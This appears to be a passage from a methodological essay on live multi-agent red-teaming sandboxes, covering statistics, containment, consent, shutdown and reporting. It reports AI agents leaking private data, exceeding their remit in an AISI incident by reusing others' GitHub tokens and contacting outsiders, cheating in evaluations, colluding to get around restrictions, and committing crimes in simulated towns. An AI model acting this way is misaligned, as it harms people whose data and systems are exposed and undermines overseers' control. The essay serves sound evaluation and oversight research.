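The team should define failure before the second stage begins, preferably as something it can check in the system's state. *NRT-Bench* (2026) has five agents run a simulated industrial plant while attackers send them messages. The condition of the plant shows whether harm occurred, so no judge has to interpret a conversation. A sandbox team can detect leaks in a similar way by planting a different random number in each mailbox and searching the red-teamers' incoming messages for those numbers.

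Other failures need judgement, for instance when an agent paraphrases a medical record. *X-AgentRed* (2026) counts a case as harmful only if two language models both confirm that harm occurred, that it has a plausible cause and that the user's requests were innocent. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. If two judges work independently, and each catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, requiring both to agree will catch 81% of the real failures and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless cases.

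Judges should not know which condition a case comes from, because they may look harder for failures where they expect them. Hiding the condition is difficult when a safeguard leaves traces, such as a request for approval in the middle of a chat. The team can remove these traces, or show the judges only what left the agent's machine. AISI (2026) released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

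Someone should also read the transcripts for unintended shortcuts. CAISI found that agents sometimes use their tools to cheat in evaluations. It suggests reviewing transcripts with the help of AI, stating the rules clearly in the task, and agreeing on what agents may do. For example, an agent might prevent a secret from leaking by deleting the whole mailbox. If the definition of failure doesn't cover that outcome, the safeguard will look better than it is.

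The exercise also needs a rule for when to stop. A team that checks its results repeatedly and stops at the first significant one will report too many false effects. In a large experiment, five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 14% of the time. Running for a fixed period avoids the problem. AISI's (2026) optstop tool uses fewer resources by continuing an evaluation where uncertainty is high and ending it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. The team should also decide in advance how to count a world that it has to shut down early for safety.

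### A worked example with sixteen worlds

Suppose the team finds in the first stage that agents leak private data to persistent strangers. It then builds a checker, a second model that reads outgoing messages and holds back any that seem to contain private data. To test the checker, the team creates sixteen worlds from the same saved state and adds it to eight of them, chosen at random.

Each world has six agents, three ordinary users and five red-teamers, none of whom take part in another world. Every red-teamer gets the same brief and ten hours, spread over two weeks. A world fails if any planted secret reaches a red-teamer. The ordinary users set the same chores in every world, so the team can also see whether the checker interferes with their work.

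At the end, 6 of the 8 worlds without the checker have failed, compared with 2 of the 8 with it. Although this effect looks large, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.13 (the two-sided *p*-value) that a split at least this uneven would occur if the checker made no difference. In that case, the same eight worlds would have failed regardless of which ones were randomly chosen to have the checker. Of the 12,870 ways to choose eight worlds out of sixteen, 1,698 would produce a split of 6 to 2 or worse in either direction, and 1,698 / 12,870 is about 0.13.

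| Failed without the checker | Failed with the checker | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.13 |
| 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.01 |

An inconclusive result becomes a fairly strong one if one side has one more failed world and the other has one fewer. The 6-to-2 result doesn't show that the checker is useless. If the true failure rates were 75% and 25%, an experiment of this size would reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05 only about 40% of the time. A team that wanted at least an 80% chance of reaching it would need about 36 worlds. Whetzel and colleagues recommend this calculation, called a power analysis, for choosing the number of wargames.

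#### Why more messages don't help

The analysis should compare the sixteen worlds rather than the 3,200 messages the eighty red-teamers might send, because messages within a world are not independent. Suppose 160 of the 1,600 messages sent without the checker obtain private data, compared with 80 of the 1,600 sent with it. A test that treated every message as independent would put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at less than one in a million.

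But perhaps 100 of the 160 successes came from a single world, where an early attacker persuaded an agent to treat everyone as a colleague. The other seven worlds without the checker would then have 60 successes in 1,400 messages, or about 4.3%, slightly below the 5% in the worlds with the checker. The apparently overwhelming result would depend on one event, which might just as easily have happened in a world with the checker.

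The formula for repeated attempts by one person also applies to messages within one world. If messages in the same world have a correlation of 0.3, the 3,200 messages carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. Doubling the number of messages from the same sixteen worlds would leave that figure at about 53, while doubling the number of worlds would raise it to about 105.

*X-AgentRed* illustrates the same limit in a simulated setting. It generates 250 scenarios for each agent it tests, but runs each configuration once, in a single set of services. Its results therefore show how much outcomes vary between scenarios, but not how much they would change with a different set of services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports a related criticism from NIST, the US standards institute, that common benchmark practices often rest on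 unstated assumptions or quantify uncertainty poorly.

The world is the right unit here because everyone in it shares the same agents and what those agents have learned. If the team only wanted to know whether the checker stops one fixed message to one agent, it could send that message to hundreds of separate copies of the agent and count each as a trial. This would give a precise answer but leave out persistence, shared memory and warnings between agents.

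#### What it costs

The red-teamers work 800 hours in total. Ordinary users add 240 hours if each spends five, and keeping two controllers on watch around the clock for two weeks adds 672. At an assumed $50 an hour, this labor costs about $86,000, not including the cost of running 96 agents. With 36 worlds and the same two controllers, labor would cost about $151,000, and there would be 216 agents to run.

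If the eighty red-teamers worked in pairs instead of groups of five, they could attack forty worlds instead of sixteen, which would probably make the comparison more sensitive. But two people have fewer ideas to combine than five, so the agents would face less varied pressure.

A poorly chosen definition of failure can also waste money by hiding the checker's effect. Suppose a world fails if any red-teamer obtains a secret, and each of five red-teamers independently has a 60% chance of doing so without the checker and a 30% chance with it. About 99% of worlds without the checker would fail, as would about 83% of those with it. The checker would halve each person's chance of success but lower the failure rate by only about 16 percentage points. The team can spot this problem in the first-stage results and choose a more demanding outcome, such as leaks to at least three of the five. It could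 also compare the average number of successful red-teamers per world, which still treats the world as the unit of analysis.

### Protecting people outside the exercise

Agents with email can reach people who never agreed to take part. The simplest protection is a gateway that delivers messages only to addresses whose owners have consented and holds the rest for review. The gateway makes the exercise somewhat less realistic, because an agent may notice that strangers never reply. The team can often run its own copies of websites. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* cites WebArena, a set of self-hosted sites, as evidence that a web environment can be both realistic and reproducible.

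Since the July incident, AISI has required staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. It also concluded that evaluators should assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and should limit in advance how far it can go. Before publishing its account of the incident, AISI notified GitHub, helped remove what the agents had left there, and worked with the company to inform the users the agents had contacted. A sandbox team should have a similar plan ready that names who will write to those affected.

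Containment also protects the statistical independence of parallel worlds. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reports that in the same tests GPT-5.6 Sol reused GitHub access tokens that another agent had left behind. If parallel worlds can all reach the same public site, what an agent leaves there in one world can affect the results in another.

The team that runs the exercise remains responsible for all this, even if other companies made the models. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that AISI was responsible for the operation it ran, although the models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers can still set conditions. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would review both outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test.

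### Consent and personal data

Participants in *Agents of Chaos* were volunteers, but agreeing to attack an agent doesn't mean agreeing to be harmed by it. One agent, Ash, published six researchers' names without their permission. Participants should know beforehand that the team will log their conversations, that an agent may repeat what they tell it, and that other players may lie to them or impersonate them. Ordinary users would become unusually careful if they knew when each attack was coming, but they can know what kinds to expect and agree to those.

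Withdrawing a participant's data is harder than in an ordinary study. If a participant leaves and asks the team to delete their data, it may be in the chat logs, the agent's memory files and the notes of other agents that received it. Every saved copy of an agent also contains a copy of its mailbox. The team therefore needs a list of saved copies and a date for deleting them, and it should tell participants when full removal will no longer be possible.

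Using invented secrets reduces the risk of exposing private information, but real details will still get in because people mention their families, health and employers in normal conversation. The team needs complete logs to find causes, so instead of recording less, it can restrict the raw logs to a few people and give everyone else an edited version.

Agents can also work out details that nobody told them. AISI (2026) placed an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on its research platform, with measures to hide where it was. The agent still identified the organisation running it and one of its operators, and worked out when the institute had carried out some of its research. During rehearsals, the team should therefore ask an agent to find out as much as it can about its surroundings and the people running them, then remove whatever revealed those details.

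### Who can stop it

The exercise needs someone on duty with the authority to stop any world at once, without asking the sponsor or the lead researcher. Preferably, this person has no stake in the results, since a shutdown can ruin an expensive experiment. The grounds for stopping should be in writing and might include any message to an outsider that gets past the gateway, any use of real credentials, or a participant in distress. Participants should be able to withdraw at any time.

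AISI's shutdown in July took up to an hour. That is fast for an organisation, but an agent can send hundreds of emails in that time, so limits on messages and spending should take effect automatically, before anyone has read the log. Agents also work at night and at weekends, so the team must either pay people to watch them then or suspend every world for the same hours. The team should test the shutdown during the full rehearsal and check that no background script keeps running on an agent's machine afterwards.

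## How should the results be reported?

If a control group restarts an agent or shuts down a world early, it changes what the exercise can show, but readers will know this only if the team reports it. Readers can often rerun a benchmark themselves, but they can't repeat two weeks of conversations between the same people and agents, so they depend almost entirely on what the team wrote down.

### What auditors found in defence

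In 2023, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed wargaming at the Department of Defense and identified 13 principles for running a good game that the department's organisations commonly used. But it also found barriers to using data from past games, because the department kept the data in systems that did not share it with others. These barriers existed even though the department had created a repository for wargame information after a 2015 initiative, so an archive alone was not enough.

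Heath, a colonel who led the Joint Staff's gaming division, was more optimistic and expected two of its initiatives to help organisations share information. GAO's finding deserves more weight because Heath was judging programmes that his own division helped to run.

GAO found that organisations did not share information about upcoming wargames either. Announcing sandbox exercises in advance would also let readers notice when no report followed. If ten laboratories ran sandboxes and only the three that saw dramatic failures published, every published exercise would contain a dramatic failure, even though seven of the ten exercises had none.

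None of the five US military services had standard education or qualifications for wargamers. GAO recommended weighing the costs and benefits of creating such standards. Defence officials had told GAO that a "one size fits all" approach would limit what wargames could do. Sandboxes vary just as much, so a reporting standard should require facts about a sandbox's design without prescribing the design.

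Some critics saw problems beyond access. *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), from the US think tank CNAS, argues that many wargame reports rest on bad data and reflect institutional and personal bias. Becca Wasser, who ran CNAS's gaming lab, told the journalist Gordon that participants can take different lessons from the same game. A report that gives only the organisers' conclusions hides such disagreements. The sponsor may also favour one lesson, and GAO notes that sponsors can use the results at their discretion.

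### What AI reporting standards leave out

AI evaluators have begun to write their own reporting standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist, drawn up after consulting 23 experts, for reports on tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It covers the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the results. The checklist also covers what evidence would have changed the developers' conclusion, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

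Most of these items would improve a sandbox report too. Sandbox teams might overlook one of them, the human baseline, which measures how well people do on the same task. A team could hire human assistants to do an agent's job and have the same red-teamers approach them. If the assistants also forwarded private emails to a plausible stranger, the agent's failure would seem less peculiar to language models.

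McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for benchmarks, and they note that red-teaming uses different methods. Their summary checklist covers how evaluators recruited people for a human baseline, but not how they recruited attackers. It also has no item for reporting whether organisers stepped in during a test, whether the software changed halfway through, or whether agents remembered earlier visitors. Benchmarks rarely need such items, because the model normally starts each question afresh and nobody improvises during the test.

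Other proposals have similar gaps or are more general. *Evaluation Cards* combine information about the benchmark, the model and the run in a single record, which helps people compare results from repeatable tests, but much of what matters about a sandbox run is what the people did. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, starts with the purpose of an evaluation and the contexts of use it is meant to inform. That is a good starting point for a sandbox report, but a team still has to decide which specific entries to include.

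### A checklist for a live sandbox

The checklist below adds the items needed to report a live exercise. Its last column shows example entries for the invented sixteen-world test of a checker that holds back private data.

| What to report | What readers can judge from it | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the team was looking for failures, testing a cause or estimating a rate | The team wanted to know whether the checker reduces leaks, and defined a leak before play began |
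| Versions and permissions | Whether their own agents are similar | Dated versions of the model and scaffold, all instruction files, and the tools each agent could use |
| Participants and recruitment | Whether the attackers resemble people the agents will meet | 80 red-teamers and 48 ordinary users, with their training, pay and ties to the team |
| Briefing | Whether the instructions steered people towards certain attacks | The full text, which was the same in every world |
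| Human interventions | What the agents did without help | Every restart, hint, repair and refused request, with its time, world and reason |
| Attempts | How often attacks failed | All 3,200 messages, and the result for each of the 16 worlds |
| Suspicion of a test | Whether good behaviour might disappear in deployment | How often agents mentioned a test, with and without the checker |
| Choice of cases | Whether the detailed examples are typical | The most serious leak, plus two that the team drew at random |
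| Changes midway | Whether early and late results are comparable | The team installed one security update in all 16 worlds on day six |
| Funding and interests | Who would benefit from the result | The checker's manufacturer paid, but its staff did not judge any cases |
| Limits of each claim | What the result does not support | Leaks occurred in 6 of 8 worlds without the checker and 2 of 8 with it, which could be chance |

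The record of interventions is tedious to keep, but it can change how readers interpret a success. When an agent in *Agents of Chaos* could not find the right address for its greeting email, Shapira and colleagues redirected it through Discord. Without that detail, readers might conclude that the agents could reliably find a stranger's email address from a name.

The report should also include changes to agents' instructions, even those that seem like routine maintenance. In the same exercise, one agent kept answering the same emails, so the researchers first told it to devise its own way of tracking replies, then restricted it to unread messages. An attack that relied on repeated replies might have worked under the original instruction and failed under the last one, even though the model was the same.

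Complete logs can expose participants' private details or give attackers a working method. McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing sensitive details in model reports to an independent third party and publishing a statement from that party. A sandbox team could do the same with its raw logs, and the third party would confirm that the edited version leaves out no failures, interventions or unsuccessful attacks.

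### How *Agents of Chaos* compares

*Agents of Chaos* already does much of this. Shapira and colleagues name the models, explain how they departed from OpenClaw's security advice, give the date of the software upgrade, and state that they did not try to estimate failure rates. They also report some of the failed attacks.

Their best practice is linking cases to raw logs. For the case of the wiped email client, readers can open the Discord conversation from 2 to 7 February and the record of Ash's session on the day of the reset. They can check whether Ash asked for confirmation and whether Natalie Shapira pushed harder than the summary suggests. Few of the wargames discussed earlier offer outsiders comparable records.

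The main omission is a count of attempts. It is also unclear how the cases were chosen. Shapira and colleagues call them "representative" and say that each illustrates a distinct failure mechanism. The cases may well represent the kinds of failure the team saw, but they don't show how common each kind was, because a mechanism that appeared fifty times and one that appeared once could each get one case.

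Smaller gaps would matter to someone comparing the agents. The setup section says that some agents had administrator rights but does not identify them. It also says that people started most of the agents' actions but gives no share for each agent. The exercise officially lasted two weeks, but the timeline runs from 2 to 22 February, so a reader counting failures in the live phase has to check each case's date. A one-page table of agents, permissions and dates would fill most of these gaps.

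### How easily do agents team up?

News coverage can omit the qualifications in even a careful report. In September, *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reported that AI agents "can easily team up to get around safety restrictions". The evidence was eight simulations in which Emergence AI, an enterprise AI company, tested how leading models handle cybersecurity threats.

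If "easily" means "often", we can't conclude much from eight simulations. Suppose all eight used the same setup. If the agents teamed up in every one, the true rate would probably be above about 69%. If they teamed up in only one, the rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 53%. If each simulation instead used different models or rules, each would be a single trial of its own setup.

"Easily" could also mean "with little effort". To support that, the company would need to show how long the agents took and whether anything in their instructions encouraged them to cooperate. The word "restrictions" needs explaining too, because ignoring a written rule is much easier than getting past a technical barrier.

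The company's earlier work shows how much this last distinction can matter. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* describes a May 2026 study of five simulated towns with ten agents each. The towns had the same roles and rules and differed only in the models used. The agents had to earn energy to survive. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the designers gave the agents tools for such acts, including one for arson. An agent that used the arson tool broke a rule without having to defeat any safeguard.

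| Models in the town | Recorded crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents were alive on day 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 in 15 days | Crimes were still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about 4 days | The town then collapsed |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All ten agents died within 7 days |
| A mixture | 352 in 15 days | Crimes levelled off when seven agents died |

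These figures come from one run of each town. Emergence AI says it ran each configuration several times and got different numbers but the same general pattern. It also says it does not present the results as causal claims about the models. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), who describe the platform, say they have released the prompts, logs and configurations, so outsiders can check the pattern.

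The headline of Angelo's Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), called Claude "the safest" and singled out Grok for its 180 crimes. But Gemini's town recorded almost four times as many crimes as Grok's because it lasted almost four times as long, and both averaged about 46 a day. GPT-5-mini's low total is also weak evidence of safety, since its agents did too little to stay alive.

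Claude's record is harder to dismiss because its agents stayed active for about two weeks without committing any crimes. But Claude agents in the mixed town did commit crimes. Emergence AI suggests they learned bad norms from the other agents, but they might have been retaliating, or competing for energy with agents that stole it. A fair version of the headline would be that ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents committed no crimes in one simulated town, while Claude agents in a mixed town did.

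Emergence AI also reads too much into the mixed town when it suggests the opposite, that a variety of models may limit escalation. Crimes there levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, and the three survivors had fewer opportunities for crime.

Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, was more careful and said the experiment suggests that rule-breaking and collapse "can emerge" when agents run simulated societies without human oversight. The five towns support the claim that this can happen. But none of them had human oversight for comparison, so the study doesn't show that oversight would have prevented the collapse.

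The company's main recommendation has a similar weakness. Verdict reports that the study points to a need for guardrails based on formal verification, a mathematical proof that software obeys a rule. Such guardrails may be a good idea, but the study varied only the models, so it didn't compare different kinds of guardrails. The company also works on AI agents for businesses, so it may benefit if customers worry about controlling agents. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it should be mentioned alongside the recommendation.

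Based only on the number of simulations, the September claim would read, "In at least one of eight simulations by Emergence AI, AI agents worked together to get around restrictions." A full report would replace "at least one" with the actual number, name the models, and specify whether the restrictions were written rules or technical barriers. The revised claim is still worth publishing, because even one case of agents cooperating to get around restrictions is a reason to test for this behavior.

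### One sentence about a live exercise

Reports of live exercises can also overstate their findings, though usually by less. In the abstract of *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues write that their findings establish that vulnerabilities exist "in realistic deployment settings". The claim that they exist is sound, but "realistic" is hard to reconcile with the "homebrewed" setup described a few pages later.

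A more exact version would be: "In February 2026, AI researchers got some of six OpenClaw agents to disclose private data or damage their owners' systems. The agents used Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and could run any command. They could also receive direct messages from people their owners had no reason to trust, which OpenClaw advised against."

With this version, owners can compare the setup with their own. The word "realistic" could be restored if a survey of OpenClaw users found that many of them let strangers message an agent with the same powers.
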